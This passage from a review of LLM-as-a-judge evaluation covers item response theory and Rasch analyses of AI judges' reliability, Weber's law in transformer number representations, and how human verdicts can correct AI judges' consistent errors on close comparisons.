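Researchers have also borrowed item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the properties of the exam questions. To apply it to judging, they put the answer being judged in the student's place. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, modelled the chance that a judge gives an answer a score of at least k as

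1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the answer's quality, βₖ is the quality at which that chance is one half, and α sets the steepness of the curve. A large α has the same effect as low comparison noise.

Choi and colleagues tested seven AI judges on summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and images, and made trivial changes to the instructions, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms. They called a judge consistent if the spread of quality within each score varied by less than 10% between versions of the instructions, and reliable if at least 70% of the variation in its quality estimates reflected differences between answers. No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but for coherence the spread varied by 29%.

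The reliability figure can mislead, because the model used to estimate it counts whatever is consistent in a judge's scores across the four versions of the instructions as quality. A bias that persists when the instructions contain a typo therefore makes a judge look more reliable. For images, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, yet the judges' scores had almost no correlation with people's.

The model also estimated how far apart in quality the lowest- and highest-scored answers were. This distance was wider for AI judges than for people on almost every criterion, and up to 4.4 times as wide for images. That doesn't mean AI judges have smaller JNDs, because a judge that reserves its top and bottom scores for extreme cases will show a wide distance even if it cannot tell two similar answers apart.

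Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether people and AI judges find the same things hard. Eight people and 17 small open models rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted a version of the Rasch model to each group, in which the log odds of giving one score instead of the score below it are

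summary quality − judge's severity − severity of the criterion − threshold for the score

A rating task counted as hard if the ratings were still far from the model's predictions after these adjustments. People's and AI judges' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their measures of hardness had a correlation of only 0.15. Checking consistency was harder for the AI judges, with 74.7% of cases above their median hardness, compared with 50.8% for people. Judging coherence was harder for people, at 57.3% compared with 34.8% for the AI judges.

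The low correlation for hardness is partly due to noise, since eight ratings only roughly measure how hard one summary is for people. The contrast between consistency and coherence is more convincing because each figure is an average over 1,600 summaries. But the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, and different things may be hard for leading models.

### Weber's law in language models

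*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether language models follow Weber's law when they compare amounts. In three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the internal representations of numbers were spaced roughly by ratio, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200.

The models' behaviour was less uniform. When asked which of two numbers was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", Llama and Qwen had Weber fractions of about 0.20 and 0.18, within the usual human range. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers. Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on durations and distances, possibly because the questions mixed units.

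Even Llama fits Weber's law only loosely. A judge with a Weber fraction of 0.20 should be right about 57% of the time when the larger number is 5% greater, but Llama was right 75% of the time. When the larger number is three times as great, such a judge should almost always be right, but Llama was right 89% of the time. Errors on this easier comparison look more like lapses than noise in perceiving size. The experiment also tested quantities rather than text quality, so it doesn't show that an AI judge needs a larger quality gap between two excellent answers.

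### Whether an AI judge can replace people on close pairs

A single AI judge can match a group's average view more closely than a single person can. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge matched the average view of 36 people about as well as the combined ratings of two people did. Adding more people improved the match substantially, but averaging several AI judges helped only a little.

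*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five AI judges with people on 23 pairs of systems where people had a clear preference. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reliably reproduced that preference with 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, whereas 50 or more human votes were needed on eight of them. The other three, Sonnet, Opus and Luna, failed to reproduce it on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, at any sample size tested. They may have detected faults that people missed, but in that case their verdicts measured something other than people's preferences. The 23 pairs did not include the closest ones, where even a small bias could reverse the result.

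An AI judge cannot replace people on close pairs, because it reduces random error but adds a consistent error of its own. Running it more times will not reveal that error, but comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on some of the same pairs can reveal and correct it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that AI verdicts corrected this way can give a more precise estimate than human verdicts alone.

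AI verdicts replace fewer human verdicts as the answers get closer. If AI verdicts are plentiful, they reduce the number of human verdicts needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between AI and human verdicts on the same pair. When both kinds of verdict split about evenly, r is twice the agreement rate minus one. The 780 human verdicts needed to confirm a 55% share therefore fall to about 400 with 85% agreement, but only to about 710 with 65% agreement. Agreement tends to fall on close pairs. In the study of long research reports, the AI judge agreed with experts far less often when comparing the top two systems than when comparing the best with the worst.

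Human judges should judge a random sample of pairs, not only the pairs on which AI judges disagree. In Kohli's experiment with sentences, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong.
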